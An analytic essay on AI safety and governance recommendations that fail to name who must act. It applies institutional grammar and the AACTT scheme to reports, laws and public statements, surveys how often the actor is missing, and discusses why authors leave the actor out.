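# AI safety recommendations that do not say who must act

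## The parts of a recommendation and the ways its actor can go missing

AI safety recommendations propose ways to make artificial intelligence less dangerous, such as more testing, tighter security or slower development. Researchers, companies, advocacy groups and government panels publish them in reports, open letters and policy papers. An invented example is "Advanced models must be tested before release." It includes an action (testing), a thing to act on (advanced models) and a deadline (before release), but no actor, so readers could agree with all of it and still do nothing.

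An actorless recommendation states an action or an outcome but names nobody to bring it about. It lacks an addressee, the person or body from whom the author wants action. If a recommendation says only that models should be tested, its wording allows different readings. A company that builds models can read it as a call for an official testing scheme and wait for the government to set one up. A regulator can read it as a duty on the companies, which hold the models and know them best. A hospital that buys access to a model can assume that the company or the regulator has already done the testing.

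### What a complete rule contains

The political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom published a method for breaking such sentences into parts in 1995, and a revised version appears as a chapter in Ostrom (2005), *Understanding Institutional Diversity*. They studied how groups govern themselves and wanted a single syntax for comparing any two rules. Their institutional grammar had five parts: the actor, the force of the rule (must, may, must not), the action, the conditions under which the rule applies, and the sanction for ignoring it. Later researchers added the object, which is whatever receives the action. *The Use of the Institutional Grammar 1.0 for Institutional Analysis* (Pieper, Virgüez and colleagues, 2023) dates that addition to 2011.

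Basurto, Kingsley and colleagues (2010), in *A Systematic Approach to Institutional Analysis*, illustrate the method with a traffic rule that has every part: you must stop your car at a red light, or a police officer will give you a ticket. The table below shows this rule beside the invented sentence, with the object in its own row.

| Part | Traffic rule | Invented recommendation |
|---|---|---|
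| Actor | you, the driver | missing |
| Force | must | must |
| Action | stop | test |
| Object | your car | advanced models |
| Conditions | at a red light | before release |
| Sanction | a police officer gives you a ticket | missing |

One of the two gaps is more serious than the other. *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (Frantz and Siddiki, 2022), the coding manual for the current version, treats force, object and sanction as optional. A statement that regulates behaviour needs only an actor, an action and a context. If the text gives no conditions, the context defaults to "under all conditions".

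The actor is necessary too, but the text need not name it. Where the wording only implies an actor, Frantz and Siddiki have the coder infer the actor and write it in square brackets. In their example from organic farming, "Notifications of compliance must be sent to farmers" becomes "[Certifier] must send farmers notifications of compliance". The coder can infer this because the rest of the regulation describes certifiers and their duties, and coders following the manual review the whole document before parsing any of it. Basurto and colleagues did the same with a sentence in a US transport statute that says only that the planning process shall provide for all modes of transportation. They supplied the metropolitan planning organization, the regional body that does the planning, as the implicit actor.

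Ostrom goes further and sets a default actor, so a rule that lists nobody applies to all members of the group. For example, a rule that animals must not trample the irrigation channels binds every villager. This default works because other rules determine who belongs to the village.

A policy report on AI seldom has an article of definitions or a membership that would identify who must act, so a recommendation that names no actor is addressed to whoever reads it. In "[?] must test advanced models before release", the missing actor could be the developer, a government institute or a commercial auditor, and each choice implies a different budget and legal basis.

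Some researchers exclude sentences that don't name an actor instead of inferring one. To measure how densely EU law regulates, Brandsma, Blom-Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Computational identification of regulatory statements in EU legislation*, count a sentence only if it explicitly contains an actor, a force and an action. "This Decision shall enter into force" is not counted because it contains "shall" but does not regulate anyone. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted feedback on proposed US rules, uses a similar definition, under which a statement must require, permit or prohibit an action by "a specific actor".

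The strict convention is better for recommendations, because a coder who infers the actor is doing what the company, the regulator and the hospital each did above, and they came to different answers. The strict convention still allows passive sentences that include the actor, such as "Advanced models must be tested by their developers before release." Brandsma and colleagues built their parser to look for the actor after the verb in such sentences.

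Even when a recommendation names the developer, it may still lack a sanction. Crawford and Ostrom call a statement with an actor, a force, an action and conditions a norm, which becomes a rule only when it also has an "or else". Most recommendations can be no more than norms, because the people who write reports rarely have the power to punish anyone. They can ask someone else to punish, but a sanction is a separate statement with its own actor. In Frantz and Siddiki's example, organic farmers must comply with the regulations, or else certifiers must suspend or revoke their certification, or else the US Department of Agriculture may revoke the certifier's accreditation. A recommendation can therefore leave out the actor who must comply, the actor who must impose the sanction, or both. "Developers who skip testing should face penalties" names the party that must test but not the party that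 must impose the penalty.

### Why health researchers added the actor

Health research also used a scheme that left out the actor. Implementation research studies why clinicians do not do what the evidence supports and how to change that. For decades it borrowed a scheme from social psychology called TACT, for target, action, context and time. The psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen had developed the ideas behind it to predict behaviour from attitudes. A person's attitude to voting for a political party, in a particular context and at a particular time, predicts their behaviour better than their attitude to the party does. The scheme did not need a slot for the actor, because the person who filled in the questionnaire was also the person who would or would not vote.

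Presseau, McCleary and colleagues (2019), in *Action, actor, context, target, time (AACTT)*, give the example of a plausible guideline to record a blood pressure reading in the medical records of people with diabetes. It specifies an action and a target. Adding a context (the primary care clinic) and a time (the annual diabetes review) completes the older scheme of target, action, context and time, but it is still unclear whether the doctor, the nurse or an administrator should record the reading. Because clinicians act for somebody else's benefit and share the work among themselves, Presseau and colleagues added the actor and changed the order of the parts. In AACTT, the action is a discrete, observable behaviour, and the actor is the individual or group who performs it or should perform it. The context is the physical, emotional or social setting, the target is the person with, for or on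 behalf of whom the actor acts, and the time is when the action happens and for how long.

Asking who must act also changes the action, which may turn out to be several tasks. Recording a blood pressure involves inviting the patient, taking the reading, opening the record and entering the figure, and different staff may do each. Testing a model likewise involves designing the tests, running them on the version that will go on sale, and deciding whether a bad result stops the launch. An AACTT version of the invented sentence might read: "In the month before each public release (time), the company that trained the model (actor) runs the agreed misuse tests on the final version (action), in a secure facility (context), on behalf of the people who could be harmed by misuse (target)." This wording is clumsy, but it lets someone check whether the tests were run.

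Institutional grammar has slots for force and sanction, which AACTT lacks. AACTT's "target" records whom the action is meant to benefit, which the grammar's "object" does not capture. In the clinic, the patient is the target and the blood pressure reading is the object.

### Five faults

The most obvious fault is to name no actor, as in "Frontier models should undergo independent evaluation." A reader can't tell from this sentence whether they should commission the evaluation, carry it out or pay for it.

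The sentence "We need to slow down" has a subject but doesn't identify who must act, because "we" could mean the signatories, the research field, one country or the human species. Ostrom's default of "all members of the group" doesn't help, because no one has specified the group.

A class addressee is a group named only by type, as in "AI labs should set up a shared database of safety incidents." The traffic rule also addresses a class, drivers, but it works because each driver can comply alone, knows at the red light that the rule applies, and can get a ticket as an individual. A shared database needs some lab to go first, and every lab can wait for another. It can also be unclear who belongs to a class, which laws deal with by defining it. *MAIR* (2021), which applies institutional grammar to AI regulation, parses a clause that defines a "provider" as a legal person that develops an AI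 system, and a company can use such a clause to check whether it belongs to the class. Recommendations addressed to "policymakers" or "the AI community" rarely include a definition.

A recommendation can also name a single body that lacks the power to carry it out. An example is "The national standards institute must block the release of unsafe models" in a country where the institute publishes only voluntary guidance. Institutional grammar will not detect this problem. Ostrom requires that an action be physically possible and physically avoidable, and she takes from the logician Georg Henrik von Wright the distinction between what an agent is able to do and what the agent can do without breaking a set of rules. The institute is able to write a letter forbidding a release, but the letter would have no legal effect.

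Finally, an author can name several capable actors without dividing the work between them: "Developers, regulators and auditors should ensure that models are tested." These are the three readers from the opening example, now named. Presseau and colleagues discuss the equivalent in primary care, where a guideline for "staff including nurses and physicians" may lead to diffusion of responsibility, in which each person is less ready to act when others could act instead. In some clinics the overlap may be acceptable or even desirable, so they suggest finding out whether it is a problem before making the wording more specific.

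A job title alone does not show who is responsible for an action, either. Oliveira, Conte and colleagues (2026), in *Governance in Practice*, used institutional grammar to code the roles in 54 governance files from open-source software projects. The same title, such as "maintainer", often carried different responsibilities in different projects, and different titles covered nearly the same job. Where a file did not state a role's duties, the researchers marked the field "absent" rather than guess.

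Presseau and colleagues give hand hygiene in a hospital as an example of a division of labour that works. Leaders set the policy, managers buy the gel and the dispensers, maintenance staff refill them, and nurses and surgeons clean their hands. Each group has one job, and the nurses and surgeons cannot do theirs unless the other groups have done theirs first.

### Addressee, audience, enforcer and beneficiary

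Authors also lose the actor by naming the wrong party. Suppose a newspaper prints, "Parliament should require AI developers to test their models, with fines from the regulator, so that hospitals can rely on them." The sentence mentions four parties, but only Parliament is the addressee. The developers would have a duty only once Parliament passed the law. The regulator is the enforcer, which can penalize those who do not act. The hospitals are beneficiaries. The newspaper's readers are the audience, and most of them can do nothing about it directly.

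A party's grammatical position can change from one sentence to the next. *MAIR* parses a provision whose grammatical actor is the enforcer, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which can fine EU institutions. *IG Parser* (Frantz 2025), software for coding rules in this way, lets the coder label parties with roles such as "enforcer" and "violator", since their position in the sentence does not reveal their role. AACTT handles the same problem by arranging the parties in a sequence, where the target of each step is the actor of the next. A policymaker's target is a hospital administrator, who then acts on the next target, and so on down to the patient.

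Beneficiaries cause the most confusion, because statements about rights make them the grammatical subject. "The public has a right to see the test results" seems to name an actor, but it names only a beneficiary. Ostrom, following the economist John R. Commons, points out that a permission becomes an effective right only when another rule gives somebody else a duty. In her example, the Voting Rights Act of 1965 turned African Americans' permission to vote into a right by giving the US government the duty of ensuring that they could. A recommendation that gives the public a right to test results has no actor unless it also obliges a company or agency to publish them.

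### Does it matter?

All five faults are easy to fix in the text, but whether fixing them changes anything is an empirical question. Presseau and colleagues cite an earlier proposal by Susan Michie and Marie Johnston that people are more likely to carry out a behaviour if its description covers what, who, when, where and how. Presseau and colleagues provide worksheets and worked examples, but no trial comparing recommendations that name an actor with ones that don't, and they write only that fuller specification "may help".

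The outcome to look for is uptake, which has three steps: the addressee answers the recommendation, accepts it, and carries it out. Naming the addressee might affect one step and not the others. It makes possible a duty to respond, a rule that the addressee must reply by a set date even if only to refuse, but an addressee can reply to a recommendation to test a model without testing it. A willing addressee may also be held up at a clearance point, where another participant must agree before the measure can proceed.

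Recommendations may stall for reasons other than the lack of a named addressee. Governments may lack the political will to act, agencies may lack staff or expertise, and companies may lose money by complying. If those are the main obstacles, naming an addressee will mostly settle who gets the blame. If confusion about who should act is a major obstacle, recommendations that name a capable addressee should be carried out more often than similar ones that name nobody. That comparison could still mislead, because an author who already knows of a sympathetic minister or a willing company has good reason to name them.

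## How often AI proposals leave the actor out

That comparison needs many recommendations that name an actor and many that don't, and nobody seems to have counted how AI safety reports or papers on alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) divide between the two. The available counts cover related material, including impact statements in machine-learning papers, research on AI in schools, advice to the US government, and AI rules in twenty jurisdictions. Where these counts give the share with no identifiable actor, it ranges from under a tenth to about three in ten. Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

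### Researchers' own recommendations

The closest thing to a rate comes from the 2020 conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine-learning conference. Its organizers required every accepted paper to include a statement of the work's possible good and bad effects on society. In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read statements from the conference's 1,899 papers in random order and stopped after 300, when new ones added little.

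They found 22 statements (7.3 percent) that made recommendations without assigning responsibility, and 72 (24 percent) that mentioned who might be responsible. If no statement belongs to both groups, 94 made recommendations and 23 percent of those named nobody. But one statement can make two recommendations, so the groups may overlap. If all 22 are also among the 72, only 72 statements made recommendations and the share rises to 31 percent. The sample is also small enough that an observed 23 percent of 94 statements is compatible with a true share of about 16 to 33 percent.

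The coding was also lenient. Nanayakkara and colleagues counted a responsible party even when authors only implied one. For example, they took a recommendation for further work in computer science to mean that researchers should do the work. Under the strict convention that Brandsma and colleagues applied to EU law, such statements would count as naming nobody.

Most of the responsible parties the proposals list are classes: practitioners, system designers, field experts, companies, researchers and policymakers. The exceptions are authors who took on a task themselves, such as joining policy discussions about a technology. A class can still be clear enough. One team asked "the practitioner" to check whether the method's assumptions were realistic for the application, and anyone about to use the method would know they were meant. Another team wrote that it would welcome regulatory efforts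 toward a legal framework that respects users' privacy, but didn't say who should make those efforts.

Far more statements mention who might feel the effects of the research (193) than who might be responsible for dealing with them (72), but many statements recommended nothing, so they had no actor to name. NeurIPS had asked only for consequences. Most submissions had a statement of about 100 words, and in a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted to the conference, a majority had spent less than two hours on theirs. Most of these papers were also not about safety. The NeurIPS figure is weak evidence about policy reports, because authors who spend months on a report may well say who must act more often.

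*The Policy Deficit in AI x Social-Emotional Learning Research* (Tran, Liu and Nguyen, 2026) counted individual claims instead of whole statements. It reviewed 65 papers on AI and social-emotional learning, which covers skills such as managing emotions and getting on with others. Only 18 of the papers drew any implication for policy, and they made 31 separate claims. The researchers coded each claim for who should act, what they should do, why, when and where, and how strongly it was worded.

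The actor was unclear in four of the 31 claims, or 13 percent. "Policymakers" appeared in 15, and educational authorities or institutions in seven. Twelve claims mixed policy actors with others, such as teachers and curriculum designers, and Tran and colleagues had trouble telling who was meant to do what. But 24 of the claims used forceful language such as "must", "require" or "need to".

The 13 percent is probably too low as well, because a paper counted as having a policy implication only if it mentioned policy or policymakers, or directed its advice at educational leaders or organizations. A paper whose only advice was "Children's emotional data must be protected" would meet neither condition, so the researchers would record it as having no policy implications, rather than as having one that doesn't say who must act.

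### Advice with a known recipient

The largest collection of AI recommendations has the opposite problem, because all its contributors were writing to the same office. In early 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what should go into an AI Action Plan and received 10,068 submissions. About 93 percent came from individuals, most of them very short and nearly all about copyright. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from the 721 submissions by organizations.

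In IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), each recommendation can have an "assignee", the specific government office or agency it focuses on. The Department of Commerce was the most common assignee, at around 12 percent. The Executive Office of the President had 10 percent, the National Science Foundation 7 percent and the Department of Defense 6 percent.

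The write-up does not give the share of recommendations with no assignee, and it can't be calculated from the other figures, because IFP bases some percentages on all recommendations and others only on those with an assignee. Commerce's 12 percent would be about 574 recommendations if it applied to all 4,784. If half of them had no assignee and the 12 percent applied only to the rest, it would be about 287.

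A count of the blank assignee fields in IFP's public database would show how many recommendations have no assigned agency, but a blank field does not show that a recommendation has no actor. The White House had asked what the administration should do, so a recommendation that named no office still applied to the federal government by default, without specifying which agency should act. Ostrom's irrigation rule applied to every villager in much the same way. A recommendation addressed to AI companies could also have a blank field, because the field covers only parts of the government.

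A recommendation's assignee can also differ from the party that must act. Many submissions recommended a much larger budget for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that administers export controls on chips. The bureau is the obvious assignee, but Congress would have to approve the money.

About 605 of the recommendations concerned evidence of the risks from AI, the subject closest to that of AI safety reports. IFP summarizes one group of them as requiring tests by "frontier model developers and/or third-party auditors", where frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time. The "and/or" leaves open which of the two should run the tests. IFP may have introduced this ambiguity by condensing many submissions, some of which may have divided the work clearly.

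### Laws and official guidance

Legal texts should name the responsible actor more often, because a duty that falls on no one cannot be enforced. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks. The twenty jurisdictions, which include the European Union, Japan, Brazil and Kenya, host no developer of frontier models. The study found 382 relevant provisions in 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills.

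For each provision, they recorded an "obligation bearer", such as the model's provider, the organization that deploys it or a public authority. One option was "not specified", but they do not report how often they used it, and they release the provision records only on request.

The article's partial counts allow an estimate for one area, the duty to assess large-scale risks. Public authorities bear 29 provisions, given as 46 percent of the total, so the total is about 63. At least 23 fall on providers, three on deployers and three on bodies within particular sectors. That leaves about five, or 8 percent, that could fall on no one, though some of those may fall on an actor the article doesn't mention.

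The low figure is due in large part to how Schwab and colleagues selected documents for the dataset. Most had to contain at least one passage directing an identified actor to do something. This requirement excluded catalogues of good practice and most statements of aspiration, the documents that most resemble the recommendations in a safety report. National strategies were exempt, so the dataset includes some aspirational texts.

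Proposals omit the actor much more often at the next step, detecting violations. Of the 127 prohibitions in the dataset, 56 percent (about 71) name neither a monitor nor a means of detection. About 17 more include a means of detection but no monitor, so roughly 88 prohibitions, or seven in ten, assign nobody to watch for violations. The regulated party monitors itself in about 31 of the rest, and someone else monitors it in only about eight. Even among the 39 absolute bans, 27 name no means of detecting a violation.

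Of the 136 provisions on evaluating AI systems or checking claims about them, 23 set up safety institutes, testing toolkits and similar infrastructure without requiring anyone to carry out or undergo an evaluation. Each of these provisions can have a clear actor, such as a ministry that must found an institute, and still not establish who must act on a recommendation like "Advanced models must be tested before release."

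Schwab and colleagues also describe a missing actor that counting sentences would not reveal. Under every duty to report a serious AI incident, one party must report on what it controls, such as a provider on its own model. None of the instruments makes any body responsible for combining the reports. If the same failure appeared in several companies' models, each company could report its own part in full and nobody would be responsible for seeing the pattern.

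MIT's *AI Governance Map* covers more documents in less detail. It uses about 1,000 AI governance documents, mostly from the US federal government, that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected. The MIT team used a language model to identify four kinds of party in each document: proposers, who draft it; targets, who must comply; enforcers, who oversee compliance; and monitors, who track whether it works. These categories separate the party that must act from the party that can punish it, which IFP's single "assignee" field cannot do.

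The map's unit, however, is the whole document. A bill with one clearly identified target counts as having a target, even if its other twenty clauses name nobody. The share of documents with no target would therefore be much lower than the share of provisions that name no actor. The language model probably lowers the document figure further, since MIT found that it tended to record coverage wherever a text used the vocabulary of governance.

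The check on the model was also small. The project chose it after comparing several models with expert human reviewers on six documents, according to Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*. Their own analysis of 684 US federal documents covered 24 kinds of AI risk. For nearly every one, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned the risk set out measures against it in any detail. A document that only mentions a risk proposes no action, so a count limited to recommendations would leave it out, even though it is no more useful to someone wondering what to do than a recommendation that names no actor.

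### Plans, bills and frontier proposals

Chinese government plans became more specific over time about who would act, according to CSET, which compared five proposals published between 2016 and 2024. The 2016 "Internet+" plan listed ambitious projects, from smart homes to a system of standards, without specifying who would carry them out. The State Council's 2017 plan, which pledged that China would lead the world in AI by 2030, was similarly vague.

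The three later documents assign tasks. A 2021 white paper sorts actors into companies, industry bodies, government and research. The 2023 measures on generative AI list eight areas of government, from education to public security, and require providers to label generated images and videos. A draft AI law published by a group of scholars in 2024 has the most detailed duties of the five documents, but many of its provisions name only "the State" as the actor, without specifying which part of it.

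The change may have as much to do with the type of document as with the date. The two oldest are national plans, while the later ones include a regulation and a draft law, which have to make clear whom they bind. Five documents are too few to separate the two explanations, and CSET did not intend them as a comprehensive sample. The type of document matters for AI safety because most safety reports are more like plans than statutes.

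A second CSET analysis, *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), looked at five US proposals for governing frontier AI. All five gave tasks to identifiable parties. However, the researchers chose proposals with concrete recommendations because, they explained, general guidance without particular actors or actions is harder to analyse, so the result isn't evidence that US proposals usually identify who must act. The paper's lists of who would do what still show how much precision varies, even among proposals picked for being concrete.

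| Proposal | Most precisely named party | Least precisely named party |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's approach to frontier risk (2023) | OpenAI's Superalignment team | outside testers |
| *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023), from three advocacy groups | Federal Trade Commission | AI developers and companies |
| *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), from 24 scholars | none | governments |
| California's bill SB 1047 (2024) | California's Attorney General | third-party auditors |
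| Framework from four US senators (2024) | Congress | an "oversight entity" |

The scholars' paper is the closest of the five to ordinary AI safety research. In Narayanan and colleagues' list, it addresses only classes of actor: governments, regulators, AI developers, auditors, and experts who would help write standards. A regulator in Brussels or Sacramento could agree that "governments should mandate compliance with safety standards" and still wait for Washington to act. The paper is nevertheless much more specific than "models should be tested", because it says which kind of party should do each task.

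The senators' framework would require companies to notify an oversight entity before training a frontier model and to obtain a licence from it before deployment. The senators left open whether this entity would be a new agency, an existing one or a committee drawn from several agencies. They also specified no consequences for developers who broke the rules.

SB 1047, a California bill, comes closest to a complete rule that says who must act, what they must do, and who enforces it. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol and hire an auditor, and the Attorney General could have sued those who broke the law. The bill used a threshold of computing power to define which models it covered, so a company could check whether the duties applied to it. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

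OpenAI could be more precise than any of the others because it was mostly assigning work to itself. But one assignment soon went out of date, because OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team it had made responsible for keeping AI systems in line with human intentions. A recommendation addressed to "AI developers" would still have applied.

### Two public statements

Short public statements get far more attention than any of these documents and have less room for detail. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement whose signatories included the heads of several leading AI companies. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and then compares that risk with pandemics and nuclear war.

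In the institutional grammar, the sentence has a force ("should") but no actor. The word "global" doesn't supply one, since it could mean every government, every company or every person. The sentence also lacks an action, because a priority is a rank, not something anyone does. A government could sign a treaty, fund a laboratory or give a speech, and in each case claim to have followed the advice.

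In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, organized a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for developing it.

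This sentence does contain an actor, "we", but "we" are the signatories, who only call for the prohibition. They don't specify who would enact the ban, enforce it, decide when scientists agree, judge whether public support is strong, or lift the ban. A national parliament could do most of this within its own borders, but a worldwide ban would need a treaty, so omitting the actor also leaves the scale of the demand unclear. Readers can infer with confidence only that any developer working on superintelligence would have to stop.

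A statement can also name a party without recommending anything. For example, an open letter that said only that a particular AI company was unsafe would judge the company without saying what anyone should do. A reader who agreed might conclude that the company should stop, that investors should avoid its shares, or that a regulator should step in.

The extinction and superintelligence statements are not a representative sample of public statements on AI. Others have been clearer about whom they address. The 2023 pause letter addressed AI labs, and the 2025 call for AI red lines addressed governments.

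### What a full count would need

A count for AI safety as a whole would need to start from a list of documents, such as every policy report that a fixed set of organizations published in a given year, plus papers from the main alignment conferences and workshops. Using only well-known proposals would repeat the problem with the five US ones. Reports, research papers, open letters and bills would need separate figures because, judging by the Chinese documents, the type of text seems to affect how often it names an actor.

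The researchers would then have to find the recommendations without searching for the actor. Searching for "policymakers" would miss recommendations that name no actor, and searching for "should" and "must" would miss the superintelligence statement, which contains neither word. Many reports also phrase their advice as commands with no stated subject, such as "Increase funding for safety research". People would have to read at least some of the documents in full to learn how much a search had missed.

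Coders would need to assign each recommendation one code for its actor: nobody, an undefined "we", a class of actors, several parties with no division of work, or a single named body. They should record any enforcer separately, as MIT did. They should also note whether the document has a stated recipient, so that a reply to a White House request doesn't count as actorless merely because it omits "the federal government". Coders could not tell from the wording alone whether a named body has the power to act, because that is a legal question.

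A researcher needs about 290 independent recommendations to estimate a share near 25 percent to within five percentage points with 95 percent confidence (1.96² × 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 0.05²). Recommendations from the same report tend to resemble each other, so the sample would have to be larger, perhaps several hundred recommendations from a hundred or more reports. Two people should code at least part of the sample separately and publish how often they agreed.

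Language models make a much larger count practical, as IFP's 4,784 recommendations show, but their output would need closer checking than MIT could do with six documents. Schwab and colleagues had a researcher check every value their model proposed against the original text. The main risk is that a model will fill in an actor the text doesn't name because the context makes one likely. Researchers could test for this by deleting the actor from sentences that name one and measuring how often the model still reports an actor.

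## Why authors leave the actor out

Some authors leave the actor out because they never worked out who should act. Others know, or could find out, but omit the actor on purpose, usually to keep more people's support. Counting the sentences that lack an actor can't show which reason applies, since "Advanced models must be tested before release" reads the same either way. The difference matters because the first group needs to learn which office holds which power, while the second needs a plan for naming an actor later.

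### Ideas that nobody carries

Jason Green-Lowe's *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), a sequence of seven posts, makes the fullest case for neglect as an explanation. Green-Lowe directed the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a US group that lobbied Congress for AI safety laws and has since closed for lack of funding. The fifth post, "Orphaned Policies", lists eleven proposals that, as far as Green-Lowe knew, nobody had developed far enough for a government or company to adopt.

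One proposal is an antitrust waiver. Competitors normally can't meet to agree on changes to their business, which gives AI companies an excuse not to negotiate common safety standards. In 2021 a legal research group proposed that the government promise not to prosecute such meetings. The Assistant Attorney General for Antitrust could sign a letter making that promise, but nobody had drafted it. Another proposal is a windfall clause, under which AI companies would commit in advance to share most of the profits from transformative AI. The original 2020 paper included a schedule of rates, but nobody had written the clause or asked a particular company to adopt it. A third is government monitoring of large computing clusters, but it was still unclear who would inspect them and who would pay.

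Some orphaned policies do name an actor. The windfall clause was addressed to AI companies and the waiver to the government, but both lacked someone to pick the company or official, write the document and deliver it.

Green-Lowe blames a shortage of people who do this work, and estimates that US AI governance has at least three researchers for every advocate. Using relevant organizations' public websites and some information from LinkedIn, Green-Lowe sorted staff by job title, counting a "policy analyst" as a researcher and a "government relations associate" as an advocate. Managers and support staff were divided according to what their organization did. This gave 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 to one.

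The count left out CAIP's ten staff, whom Green-Lowe expected to lose their jobs. If all ten counted as advocates, the ratio of researchers to advocates would be about 3.1. The count also left out several research groups in Britain and the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Including them would raise the ratio. Green-Lowe also allowed for researchers who do some advocacy. If they spend a tenth of their time on it and are half as effective as professionals, the ratio falls to roughly 180 to 65, or 2.8. The estimate of about three therefore looks fairly robust. But Green-Lowe chose whom to count, did not publish the list, and was trying to raise money for an advocacy group at the time.

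Green-Lowe argues that three researchers for every advocate is too many, comparing researchers to surveyors on a building site. A site with 1,000 builders can use a full-time surveyor, but if only two people are working there, both should be putting up walls. Research on AI policy mostly helps by making advocates more effective, so it is worth less when there are few advocates to use it.

This is a better explanation for why proposals go unread than for why they name no actor, since an author can name a department without hiring a lobbyist. But people who meet officials are soon asked who should act. When CAIP promoted its model law, one of the most common questions was which Cabinet department should run the new office it proposed. CAIP's staff had to study how three departments were organized. They also talked to employees of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an obvious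 candidate, and learned that it did not regulate anyone and did not want to host enforcement. They concluded that the Department of Commerce would need a new regulatory office. Green-Lowe doubts that a literature review would have revealed this, because academic papers rarely discuss what an agency is willing to do.

Authors who never have these conversations can publish advice that nobody could act on. Green-Lowe gives the example of the US research organization RAND, whose 73-page report on extinction risk suggested reducing nuclear stockpiles and preparing for pandemics but did not specify who should do either. Similarly, the economist Daron Acemoglu suggested that the economy would do better if AI were used to create new tasks for workers, but Green-Lowe could not tell who was supposed to bring that about.

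Advocates also start out not knowing who has the power to act. In *Existential AI Safety needs an effective social movement*, a volunteer describes spending about six hours on a first email to a politician. At the meeting that followed, the politician's aide began by saying that frontier AI was not their member's department and that they could do nothing about it. The volunteer learned this by meeting the aide, but someone who writes a report for "policymakers" may never hear that those who read it had no power over the matter.

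### Objections to the orphan argument

One reader of "Orphaned Policies" replied that there should be far more proposals than finished drafts, because a few policies probably do most of the good, some would do harm, and it is easier to discard a bad idea before anyone writes a bill. The reader thought only three of the eleven policies were both clearly good and worth prioritizing. Green-Lowe agreed that five or ten ideas for every draft would be reasonable, but objected to spending five or ten times as many hours on ideas as on drafting.

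An early paper can reasonably leave the actor out. An author who only wants to know whether a testing rule would catch dangerous models doesn't yet need to choose which agency should be responsible for it. This defence is weaker for a document that ends with a list of recommendations, because its author has already decided that the ideas are good enough to act on.

Another reader argued that many more people agree on the risks than on the solutions, so spreading awareness of the risks might be more productive than pushing a particular policy. An author who accepts this argument might leave the actor out deliberately.

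Authors probably also leave the actor out because they are seldom rewarded for naming one. Researchers build careers on publications and citations, which measure whether other researchers noticed an idea. Green-Lowe adds that the major funders of work on catastrophic AI risk are staffed mostly by academic researchers, and so tend to undervalue advocacy. Green-Lowe is an advocate explaining why funders turned advocates down, and CAIP had problems of its own, including hiring too quickly. Still, if a funder never asks who adopted an author's last report, the author has little reason to spend a week working out which office should act on the next one.

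Some authors are also cautious for legal reasons. Donations to US charities pay for much of this research, and the law limits how much direct political advocacy charities can do. Green-Lowe points out that the law lets nonpartisan research take a position if it presents the facts fully and fairly. A researcher can therefore conclude that a particular agency should run a testing scheme without endorsing a candidate or campaigning for a bill.

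Green-Lowe's own example of a specific proposal shows that naming an organization is not enough to settle who must act. In it, the US Department of Energy hires three full-time staff to collect annual reports on the location of certain advanced AI chips. The department could hire the staff, but the sentence does not identify who would require the chips' owners to file the reports.

### Vagueness that gathers signatures

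An organizer who wants a long and varied list of signatures on a statement about AI has an obvious reason to leave out who should act, by what date and with what penalty, because each detail could put off some signers. Suppose 1,000 people would sign a statement that advanced AI is dangerous. If adding each of the three details put off a fifth of the people still willing to sign, 512 would remain. These numbers are invented, and some people might sign only if the text were more specific.

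Communication researchers call this strategic ambiguity. In *Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication*, Eisenberg (1984) argued that clarity is a poor standard for judging how well people in organizations communicate, because they often have several conflicting goals. Ambiguity can make change easier and promote "unified diversity", in which people unite behind the same words while understanding them differently. But it also "preserves privileged positions", because people interpret a vague statement in line with what they already think of the speaker, and a powerful speaker who makes no definite promise does not have to give anything up.

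Leaving out the actor can help a statement win support, as it did for the one-sentence statement on extinction risk from 2023. The statement was much harder to dismiss because company heads signed it, and they probably would not have done so if it had said that their companies should stop training larger models. Because it didn't say who should act, they could sign it and carry on as before, even though they were the people best placed to act.

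Most research on strategic ambiguity concerns vague goals within an organization, so it gives less support to leaving out the actor than it may seem to. Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010), in *Strategic ambiguity as a rhetorical resource for enabling multiple interests*, followed a British business school for three years as it pursued "internationalization". Different groups of staff interpreted the word to suit their own interests. They never agreed on its meaning, but they managed to act together, at least for a time. The school had also made it clear who was responsible for acting on this vague goal, by setting up a group in 2001 to develop the strategy and work out how to implement it.

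*The Burden of Ambiguity* (2018) comes closer to a direct test because it studies a cooperative whose bylaws and job descriptions were both ambiguous. The vague bylaws helped the cooperative by letting members reinterpret its goals and make the changes it needed to become solvent, but the vague job descriptions left key positions dysfunctional and led to a crisis. A single cooperative can't establish a general rule, but the result suggests that people can cope with disagreement about goals more easily than with confusion about who does what.

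Vagueness can also work when a powerful body controls what happens next. *Strategic ambiguity in communicating public sector change*, a case study of New Zealand's major science-funding agency, argues that ambiguous wording can draw varied and creative responses from outsiders. A funding agency can then back the responses it likes, but the organizers of an open letter usually have no such power over its readers.

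### Agreeing on what to do without agreeing why

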